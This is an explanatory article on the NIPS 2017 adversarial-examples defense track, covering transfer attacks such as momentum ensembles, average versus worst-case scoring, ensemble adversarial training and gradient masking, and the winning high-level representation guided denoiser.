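# Defending image classifiers against unknown transferred adversarial examples: the NIPS 2017 defense track

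## What did the defense track ask for, and how was it scored?

The NIPS 2017 defense track was a contest to build image classifiers that correctly label pictures that someone has tampered with. It was part of a competition on adversarial examples that Google Brain, an AI research group, organised for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams in two attack tracks wrote programs that alter pictures, teams in the defense track wrote classifiers, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defenses. Defense teams did not know which attacks they would face, and attack teams could not look inside the defenses or test pictures on them.

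### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but adding noise too faint for people to notice makes it label the photograph a gibbon. The contest set a perturbation limit, ε, which is the most that any colour value of any pixel may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each pixel's red, green and blue values change by up to 16.

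Such small changes can do damage because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier, which multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the vector of weights, x the picture and η the perturbation, then

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

An attacker who may change each input value by at most ε shifts the output most with the perturbation η = ε sign(w), which moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n input values and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the size of the picture, and a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. On a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by a quarter of its range.

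Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. Write J(x, y) for the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the true label y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

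$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).$$

An iterative attack takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right) \right\}.$$

Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Starting from a random point inside that range makes the attack even stronger, and researchers usually call that version projected gradient descent (PGD).

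Computing the gradient in these formulas requires a model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can compute the adversarial example on another model, called the source model, and send it to the target. Often the example fools the target too, which is called transfer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers' report on the contest, that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

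Why adversarial examples transfer between models is still only partly understood. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one model tends to cause errors in the others. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found support for this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, which showed that adversarial examples fill a continuous region of about 25 dimensions around an image and that two models share a significant part of this region.

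Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the overlap to the data. They perturbed training pictures until a standard classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, relabelled the pictures with those classes, and trained new networks on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset where guessing gives 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. The original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds of network that learned most from the mislabelled set.

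Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation of transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, based on how networks represent concepts. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlap. In toy networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the training data pushed separate networks toward the same arrangement of concepts. They present this mechanism as one sufficient cause among several, and still call transfer "incompletely understood".

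Tramèr and colleagues found settings where adversarial examples fail to transfer between models, which gives defenders some hope. They concluded that a model might resist transferred attacks even while it remains vulnerable to direct ones. The defense track tested roughly that possibility.

The 2017 defense track admitted only black-box transfer attackers, who have no access to the target's weights, cannot query it, and rely on transfer alone. A white-box attacker, by contrast, knows everything about the target, including its defense and its weights, and can follow its gradients directly. A query-based attacker lacks the weights but can submit inputs and see the outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, from decision-based attacks, which use only the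 final label. Attackers can use either kind of output to guide a search or help train a copy of the target. The next year's competition let attackers query each model up to 1,000 times per sample, according to the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* page.

### The rules of the contest

Kurakin and colleagues held a contest because researchers who propose a defense normally also choose the attacks that test it. They may choose weak attacks or fail to think of the one that works, so an outsider cannot tell whether good results reflect a strong defense or a weak test. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and want them to succeed. The organisers considered this weaker evidence than a mathematical proof of robustness, which is hard to obtain for deep networks, but much stronger than researchers' tests of their own defenses.

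The task was to classify images into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, so teams could start from existing classifiers and focus on the adversarial part. To stop anyone from tuning an entry to familiar pictures, the organisers gathered images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. Labelling by classifier probably favours pictures that an ordinary network already gets right, so errors in the final should mostly reflect the attacks rather than the difficulty of the photographs.

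Attack programs were either non-targeted, succeeding if the classifier gave any wrong label, or targeted, succeeding only if it gave a specific wrong label that the organisers assigned. A defense earned one point whenever it gave the true label and none otherwise, whichever kind of attack it faced.

The organisers gave the programs pictures in batches of 100. For each batch they drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and passed the value to the attack. (Team iwiwi's section of the organisers' report describes thirteen possible values, from 4/255 to 16/255.) After an attack had run, they clipped its pictures to within ε of the originals, so no team could gain by exceeding ε. Every program had 500 seconds per batch. The winning defense used a median of 51 seconds and the winning non-targeted attack 423, so the time limit mostly constrained the attackers.

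The competition opened in July 2017. Optional development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September scored submissions against one another on the development images. Only the final round, with a 1 October deadline, decided the ranking. It drew 107 defenses, 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks.

### The strongest attack

The attack with the highest average fooling rate came from TsAIL, a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing that won both attack tracks and the defense track. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, starting from a trade-off between two older attacks. FGSM takes one big step on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. This assumption fails over longer distances, so FGSM often fails to fool even the model it was computed on. The iterative attack follows the source model's loss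 so closely that it ends at a perturbation specific to that model. With Inception v3, a common Google image classifier, as the source and ε at 16/255, FGSM fooled the source on 72.3% of pictures and the iterative attack fooled it on 100%. Against a different network, Inception v4, FGSM did better, fooling it on 28.2% of pictures compared with 22.8% for the iterative attack.

TsAIL's remedy was to let each step remember the earlier ones. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and moves along its sign:

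$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\left\| \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \right\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

starting from g₀ = 0 and x₀ = x. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts all the steps on one scale, since raw gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. TsAIL used μ = 1, so that nothing fades and g is simply the sum of all normalised gradients so far. With T steps of size α = ε/T the total change cannot exceed ε, and the contest entry took ten.

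On the same test against Inception v4, the momentum attack succeeded 48.8% of the time, while still fooling its source model on every picture. Dong and colleagues showed that momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which they think makes the attack less dependent on the source model's peculiarities. They also say the attack may transfer better simply because steadier steps add up to a larger overall perturbation, still within ε. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still use the method as the default base for most of the newer attacks they compare. In their tests, with ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as the target, it fooled the target on 57.9% of pictures, compared with 36.5% for the plain iterative attack and 54.6% for FGSM.

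The other ingredient was a group of source models. An example that fools several networks at once has a better chance of fooling one more, so TsAIL averaged the networks' logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities, and attacked the average:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

When the momentum attack used three ordinary networks to make its examples, 87.9% of them fooled a fourth network, Inception v3, that the attack had not used. The contest entry used eight publicly available networks, four with ordinary training and four whose training included adversarial examples. Seven had equal weight, and the eighth had a quarter of that weight.

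One of those eight, an Inception-ResNet v2 trained partly on adversarial examples computed on other models, was also the best baseline defense the organisers supplied. TsAIL's attack was close to a white-box attack on that baseline, because the attackers had its weights all along. Attackers knew less about a defense if the team had altered a public model than if it had submitted one unchanged.

TsAIL's attack was the strongest on average, causing errors on 78.2% of pictures across the defenses, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best baseline attack. However, at least one defense limited the error rate from TsAIL's attack to 13.6%. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang's attack, randomly distorted the picture while computing each gradient. It averaged 77.7% and caused errors on at least 34.1% of pictures against every defense.

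Not all the attacks worked this way. Team iwiwi, from the company Preferred Networks, trained a network that turns a clean image directly into an adversarial one, with no gradient steps during the attack. It placed fourth among the non-targeted attacks, and first in a participant's separate analysis that gave more credit for fooling strong defenses. A defense prepared only for FGSM and its descendants would have faced an unfamiliar kind of attack.

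### Average score and worst-case score

A defense's official score was its accuracy averaged over all attacks and all pictures. With A for the set of attacks, N for the number of pictures, Iₖ for the k-th picture and d for the defense, the formula reads

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\, d(a(I_k)) = \mathrm{TrueLabel}_k \,\right],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. An attack entered A only if it had processed every picture without crashing or running out of time. After the contest the organisers also computed a worst-case score, the defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

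$$\mathrm{worst}(d) = \frac{1}{N} \min_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\, d(a(I_k)) = \mathrm{TrueLabel}_k \,\right].$$

The table gives both figures for the top five defenses, the best baseline, and the entry with the highest worst-case score.

| Rank | Defense | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
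| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TsAIL's entry, which uses a network to remove the perturbation from each image before classifying it, beat the best baseline by 18 points. Yet one attack in the pool reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Both figures are possible because the score combined results across all the attacks, so a defense could do badly against one and still score well overall.

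TsAIL earned 691,044 points, and its score was 0.953164. Dividing the points by the score gives 725,000 judgements, or 145 attacks on 5,000 pictures each. The number 145 is inferred from the published table, but the other rows give the same result. It also fits the rules, since teams submitted 156 attacks and those that failed on any picture did not count. Each attack therefore determined 1/145 of the score, or about 0.7 percentage points. If TsAIL's accuracy against its worst attack was 11.8%, its accuracy against the other 144 must have averaged 95.9%, and the worst attack lowered that average by only 0.6 percentage points. An attack that fooled the defense on every picture would have lowered it by about 0.7.

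TsAIL's defense made 33,956 errors in all, 4,408 of them against its worst attack, so at most seven of the 145 attacks can have done that much harm. Most of the attacks failed against it. But TsAIL finished only 21,489 points ahead of iyswim, a little over four attacks' worth of pictures. Half a dozen more attacks like its worst one would have lost TsAIL first place if iyswim had handled them as well as it handled the rest.

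The average also depends on which attacks were entered. Only 91 non-targeted attacks existed, so at least 54 of the 145 must have been targeted, a type that Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker. Each weak attack raises the average score of every defense that withstands it. Weak attacks can't inflate the worst-case score, because adding an attack can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged.

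The average still has some value, because an attacker who cannot query the target can't be sure which of the 145 programs will break it and may pick one that fails. But attackers can also test programs on public models and discard those that perform badly, so a defense's accuracy against them would fall somewhere between its average and its worst case. Rafael Moraes's entry, which the official ranking placed 24th, is a strong candidate for anyone worried about such an attacker. Its average accuracy was 8 points lower than TsAIL's, but its worst-case accuracy was 42 points higher.

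The organisers took the gap between the scores as a sign that a model can have high accuracy on average and still be open to an adversary who finds the right examples, though they also thought that practical systems might achieve "reasonable" robustness in the black-box case. The best worst-case score was 53.6%, but even that is a minimum over attacks whose makers could not examine the defense. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the proposal for the following year's contest, warns that a model may seem robust in such a test only because the attacks used on it fail. The 2018 contest therefore ran models and attacks against each other continuously, so that attackers could adapt to the defenses.

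## How much does it help to train on attacks made for other models?

The contest's best baseline, an Inception-ResNet v2, was trained partly on adversarial examples computed on other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed this method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* because models trained only on their own adversarial examples were weak against transferred ones. In their tests, the method cut the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. The model led the contest's first development round, but 55 other defenses had overtaken it by the final.

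### How adversarial training can go wrong

Adversarial training means adding adversarial examples to the data a model learns from. In its ideal form it solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x^{adv}, y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within ε can cause on picture x. The outer minimum chooses the weights θ so that even this perturbation does little harm on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it. Iterative attacks are expensive at the scale of ImageNet, and earlier work at Google had therefore used a single step. The step was a variant of FGSM that moves the picture toward the class the model considers least likely, y_LL:

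$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\right).$$

With this shortcut, training lowers the loss on whatever picture the single step produces, which can happen in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no picture within ε has a high loss. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient no longer points toward the harmful perturbations. The single step then yields weak adversarial examples and the training loss falls, although strong adversarial examples still exist nearby. Tramèr and colleagues relate this failure, called gradient masking, to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

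The false solution appeared in an Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks. With ε at 16/256, the white-box single-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, only slightly above the 22.0% on unaltered images. The same attack caused 69.6% errors on an ordinary Inception v3, so the training seemed to have worked. But the most damaging attack transferred from another network caused 40.8% errors. An attack made without access to the model was more effective than one made using its weights, which strongly suggests that the model's own gradients were misleading.

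A small change to the white-box attack confirmed this. The attacker spends half of ε on a step in a random direction and only then computes the gradient:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{adv} = x' - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y_{LL})\right),$$

where z is random noise. The error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step caused only 58.3%, so a random first step served the attacker better than one that followed the model's gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3 the two-step attack was the stronger one, at 86.3% against 80.0%.

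Two further measurements rule out simpler explanations. The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained model (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so they had not simply shrunk. Single-step examples computed on the adversarially trained model were also worse at fooling other networks, causing 31.1% errors on Inception v4 compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. This means that training had weakened the attack itself, rather than merely leading the model to memorise what the attack's images look like.

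### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues closed most of the loophole by taking adversarial examples from networks that training cannot change. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a few networks that have already finished training and freeze their weights. For the contest model these were an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2.
2. For each batch of 16 pictures, pick a source model at random from the frozen networks and the model in training.
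3. Compute single-step adversarial examples on that source and replace half of the batch with them, keeping the true labels.
4. Update the weights of the model in training on the mixed batch.

When the adversarial examples come from a frozen network, the model in training cannot lower its loss on them by distorting its own gradients, so it has to classify them correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, they also reasonably approximate the inner maximum, the highest loss that an allowed perturbation could cause. About a third of the batches still use examples made from the model itself, so some gradient masking remains.

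The method comes with an informal theorem, adapted from research on models that learn from several sources of data and then face a new one. If the model resists the attackers used in training, its error against a future attacker is bounded, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones in training. A defender can't check this condition in advance. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues relied on experiments. They used four sources, three networks that had played no part in the training and the three combined, and ran five attacks on each. The last column of the table gives the error rate under the worst of these 20 attacks.

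| Model and training | Unaltered pictures | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own adversarial examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
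| Inception-ResNet v2, own adversarial examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception-ResNet v2, training on its own adversarial examples lowered the worst transferred error by 9.9 points, and adding other models' examples lowered it by another 7.5. Adding them reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 0.4 points. For Inception v3, adding a third frozen network lowered the transferred error by only 0.6 points and raised the white-box single-step error by 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the model in training, and much less from the variety of the attacks.

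The method had error rates similar to those of ordinary adversarial training against white-box iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues thought this mattered little for transfer, because iterative attacks transferred poorly at the time and FGSM was the strongest transferred attack in their tests. TsAIL's momentum attack soon weakened this argument, because it kept the strength of an iterative attack and also transferred well.

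### The baseline's fall in the contest

The Inception-ResNet v2 placed first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. It classified 97.9% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so that round's attacks lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Its developers then published the weights, and it scored 77.3% in the final.

The release certainly gave attackers something to use. TsAIL, Sangxia Huang and team iwiwi all included the model among their sources, and iwiwi also fed its gradients into their attack network as hints. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as team erko, measured how much this can matter, in a test that Kurakin and colleagues include in their report. Adversarial examples computed on seven undefended networks fooled the model on 23.75% of pictures. When the sources were four adversarially trained networks, this model among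 them, the figure was 94.38%. (All of erko's percentages are multiples of 1/160, so the test probably used only 160 pictures, but a gap of 70 points is far too large to be chance.)

We can only infer whether the release caused the whole fall, because the attacks had also improved and the final used different pictures. The pictures are a less likely cause than the attacks, since the organisers collected and labelled both sets in the same way. Huang tested his own attack on two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models that he had not used to build it. It fooled them on 62.8% and 58.1% of pictures, far above the 34.0% and 33.4% worst-case error rates that Tramèr and colleagues had measured. It fooled the released Inception-ResNet v2, which he had used to build it, on 87.4%. Having the target's weights thus seems to have helped a good deal, but a strong attack could fool a model on more than half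 the pictures without them.

The release affected even the two models that Huang held out, because his sources included a network trained by the same method. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied this effect with nine attacks and 181 models. Attacks on defended targets generally worked better when the source was also defended. Letting the attacker choose a defended source multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 2.15 on ImageNet and by 3.73 on CIFAR-10, although with ε at 4/255 the ImageNet loss was still only about 8 points. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report from 36 models that adversarially trained sources produce more transferable perturbations in general. But Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended sources did much better against undefended targets.

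Defenses that clean the picture before classifying it carry a similar risk. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attacks computed through one such cleaner got past other cleaners 80.4% of the time on average when all of them used the same classifier. Publishing one defended model may therefore make other people's private models easier to attack.

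### Entries built on the released model

Defenders used the weights too. Most of the top final submissions built on the released model, and the simplest of them changed only how images were preprocessed.

Team iyswim, which came second, resized each picture to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. A picture resized to 310 pixels has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions. The team also flipped the picture half of the time, repeated the process 30 times and averaged the predictions. They reasoned that an iterative attack fits its perturbation too closely to one network's weights, so resizing and padding would probably destroy the pattern. The method needed no further training and raised the average score from the bare model's 77.3% to 92.4%.

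Team erko, in fourth place, used a median filter, which removes isolated spikes by replacing each value with the median of a 2-by-2 window. The entry then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks, including the released one, on the filtered image. In the team's tests on the released model alone, the filter reduced the error rate from 94.38% to 30.63% under the attack made using the four adversarially trained networks, but raised it from 23.75% to 30.63% under the attack made using undefended networks. For an ordinary Inception v4, the filter changed little in either case. It seems to have mainly removed the advantage of attackers who had the released weights but did not expect a filter. Attackers were adapting by the end of the contest, when erko saw smoothed adversarial examples that fooled filtered defenses 50% to 60% of the time.

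Rafael Moraes's entry randomly perturbed the image and passed it to the released model. It took a median of 17 seconds per batch, the same as the bare baseline.

Tramèr and colleagues observed that defenses using their training method did better against the worst attack, and contrasted Moraes's worst-case score of 53.6% with the winner's 11.8%. They left out the bare baseline, which had exactly the same training but a worst-case score of 1.9%, so the training alone can't explain the good results. Preprocessing alone probably can't either, since erko's filter did little for an ordinary network. The defenses that held up best combined a model that had some real resistance to transferred attacks with an input step that the attackers had not planned for.

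### PubDef and later defenses

Attackers no longer need a defended source model to break the 2017 models. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), an attack computed only on Inception v3 succeeds against three ensemble adversarially trained models at rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7%. These rates aren't measured in quite the same way as the 2017 error rates, but the gap is large enough to show that the theorem's proviso no longer holds, because today's attacks are much stronger than a single gradient step on a frozen network.

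Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, updated the method for such attackers. They assume that the attacker downloads a public model, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the target, without training a model or making repeated queries. The attacker's options are then a finite list of pairs, each consisting of a source model and an attack algorithm. If πᵢ is the probability that the attacker picks pair i, the defender solves

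$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ J_\theta(x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i \, J_\theta(x^{adv}_i, y) \right].$$

None of the adversarial examples in this sum depends on θ, so training can't weaken them, and the defender can compute them all once before training starts. The defender doesn't know the πᵢ, but drawing one pair at random at each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes. The team estimated that 50 epochs of this training take about half as much computation as ordinary adversarial training with an iterative attack.

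PubDef trains on PGD examples from only a few public models. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by training method and took one from each group. For ImageNet, they used one ordinary model, one adversarially trained model and one trained to handle corrupted images. CIFAR-10 had a fourth group, of models adversarially trained under a different measure of perturbation size. The choice of groups mattered far more than the number of models. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either the fourth group or the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points, while training on all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

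The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms and scored each defense by its accuracy against the worst of the 264 pairs. On ImageNet, PubDef scored about 62% (the paper's tables give 63.0%), compared with 36.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Part of this gap exists even without an attack, because the adversarially trained model, which was built to withstand white-box attacks, classifies only 63.0% of unaltered images correctly, while PubDef classifies 78.6% and an undefended model 80.4%. The worst attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by about 16 points and the adversarially trained model's by about 27, so PubDef resisted transferred attacks better, but its advantage was smaller than the gap in scores.

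Most of the 264 attacks were new to PubDef. Its accuracy was 70.6% against the kinds of attack it had trained on and 63.0% against the most effective of the others, so the training generalised fairly well. However, a white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, and Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the weights can stay secret. The contest baseline's weights were no longer secret after the first round.

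Later work confirms that training on attacks from other models adds some protection, though how much depends on the task. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces. Attacks made on one detector fooled another 68.7% of the time. Training on PGD examples made for the detector's own architecture cut this to 34.2%, and using examples from several architectures cut it to 14.4%. That is a larger gain than Tramèr and colleagues found, but the attackers in this test used the same five architectures as the defenders. When the pictures also came from a different dataset, the gain nearly vanished, with attacks succeeding 54.1% of the time instead of 55.8%.

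*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a network that removes perturbations from a picture before it reaches a separate classifier. This cleaning network was trained on adversarial examples from ten families of networks. The training switched source after every batch, favouring networks that differed from the last one and had been used less often. The tests used Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and ε at 8/255. Against attacks from a network not used in training, the undefended classifier averaged about 5% accuracy. Training the cleaning network only on the classifier's own adversarial examples raised this to 64%, switching among the ten families at random gave 67%, and the full schedule gave 70%. Most of the improvement came from training on the classifier's own adversarial examples, and other models' examples added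 six points.

The defense averaged 71.4% accuracy across the wider set of transferred attacks, close to its 74.9% on unaltered pictures. This result is not comparable with PubDef's on ImageNet, because the test used smaller pictures and a tenth as many classes. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 66% when the attacks came from a vision transformer, a kind of network not used in the training. It was between 51% and 64% when attackers trained their own copy of the whole defense and used the copy to make the attacks. A white-box iterative attack reduced it to 0.1%.

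## How did the winning denoiser work?

TsAIL's winning defense ran each picture through a network that removes adversarial perturbations, then classified the cleaned picture. TsAIL trained this network to make the classifier's upper layers respond as they would to the original picture, whereas earlier denoisers had learned to reproduce the original pixels. The team called it a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and described its design and experiments in a 2018 conference paper (Liao, Liang and colleagues, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*).

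### Why matching pixels failed

The idea of cleaning images before classifying them predates the contest. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to turn adversarial versions of handwritten digits back into the originals. This cut one small classifier's error rate on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 2.3%. But an attacker who treats the autoencoder and classifier as one longer network, and computes gradients through both, can fool the pair with smaller changes than the classifier alone required. For a convolutional network, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio suspected that the autoencoder had extra blind spots because it was trained without regard to the classification task.

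Liao and colleagues began with the same approach on ImageNet photographs. Write x for the original picture, x* for its adversarial version and x̂ for the cleaned one. A pixel-guided denoiser learns to minimise

$$L = \| x - \hat{x} \|_1 ,$$

the sum of the absolute differences over all colour values. Judged by that measure, it worked. On attacks made for Inception v3 with ε at 16/255, it reduced the average distance from the original from 11.1 to 4.2 per colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale. Yet Inception v3 classified only 13.8% of the cleaned pictures correctly, compared with 14.4% when it had no defense at all.

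The denoiser also altered unattacked pictures, by 3.8 per colour value on average, and Inception v3 still classified 75.3% of them correctly. These pictures were about as far from their originals as another set on which the classifier failed, so the pattern of the remaining noise mattered much more than its size. The undefended scores support this. Inception v3 scored 14.5% with ε at 4/255 and 14.4% at 16/255, so shrinking a perturbation to a quarter of its strength would have gained almost nothing.

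To find out where the damage arose, Liao and colleagues measured how far a perturbed picture xₚ shifts the response of each layer. With f_l(x) for the output of layer l, the relative error is

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\| f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \|}{\| f_l(x) \|} .$$

Liao and colleagues averaged this error over 30 pictures altered by a four-step iterative attack. After pixel-guided cleaning, the error started low and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to the error for uncleaned adversarial pictures and far above the error for pictures with random noise. They call this the error amplification effect. Random noise probably does less harm because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel in each layer's sums, whereas the remains of an adversarial perturbation still line up with the weights.

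### The network and its loss

HGD uses the same network as the pixel-guided version and changes only the loss. The network is a U-net, which avoids a weakness of autoencoders: they lose fine detail by forcing the whole picture through a narrow middle section. The autoencoder that Liao and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.7% to 58.3%.

The first half of the U-net consists of five blocks of convolutional layers. Each block after the first halves the picture's width and height, so the later blocks respond to larger areas in less detail. The second half enlarges the result again in four steps, and at each step a side connection brings in the first half's output at the same resolution. The final layer estimates the perturbation, dx̂, which is then subtracted from the input:

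$$\hat{x} = x^{*} - d\hat{x} .$$

The network therefore never has to redraw the photograph. If it outputs zero, the picture passes through unchanged.

In place of the pixel comparison, HGD compares the classifier's responses to the cleaned and the original picture:

$$L = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1 .$$

At each training step, the clean and denoised images go through the same classifier, and the difference between their activations at layer l is the loss. The gradient of this loss flows back through the classifier into the denoiser, but training updates only the denoiser's weights. The loss penalizes leftover noise according to its effect on the classifier's upper layers, so the penalty is largest for noise that the classifier would amplify.

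Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

- The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the topmost convolutional layer.
- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits.
- The class-label-guided denoiser makes no comparison with the original picture. It minimises the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the cleaned picture, and is the only version that needs true labels.

### Results on ImageNet

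The main experiment used 30,000 ImageNet pictures, 30 from each class, and seven attacks. Four were FGSM, computed on Inception v3, on Inception-ResNet v2, on a ResNet-50 and on all three together. The other three were iterative attacks against all three models together, with two, four and eight steps. The attacks produced 210,000 altered copies for training, with ε drawn at random between 1/255 and 16/255.

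The tests used 10,000 different pictures. For the black-box tests, Liao and colleagues held out Inception v4 and used it to compute FGSM and a four-step iterative attack. The table gives accuracy on these attacks and on attacks made for Inception v3 itself.

| Defense | Unaltered pictures | Made for Inception v3, ε = 16/255 | Made on Inception v4, ε = 4/255 | Made on Inception v4, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
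| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Against black-box attacks at the largest ε, the logit-guided denoiser beat ensemble adversarial training by about ten points, and it cost only 0.5 points on unaltered pictures. It was also much cheaper to train. It needed at most 30 passes through 210,000 pictures, compared with about 200 passes through 1.2 million for the ensemble-trained Inception v3. (The denoiser does need a finished classifier to guide it, so the saving applies only where one already exists.)

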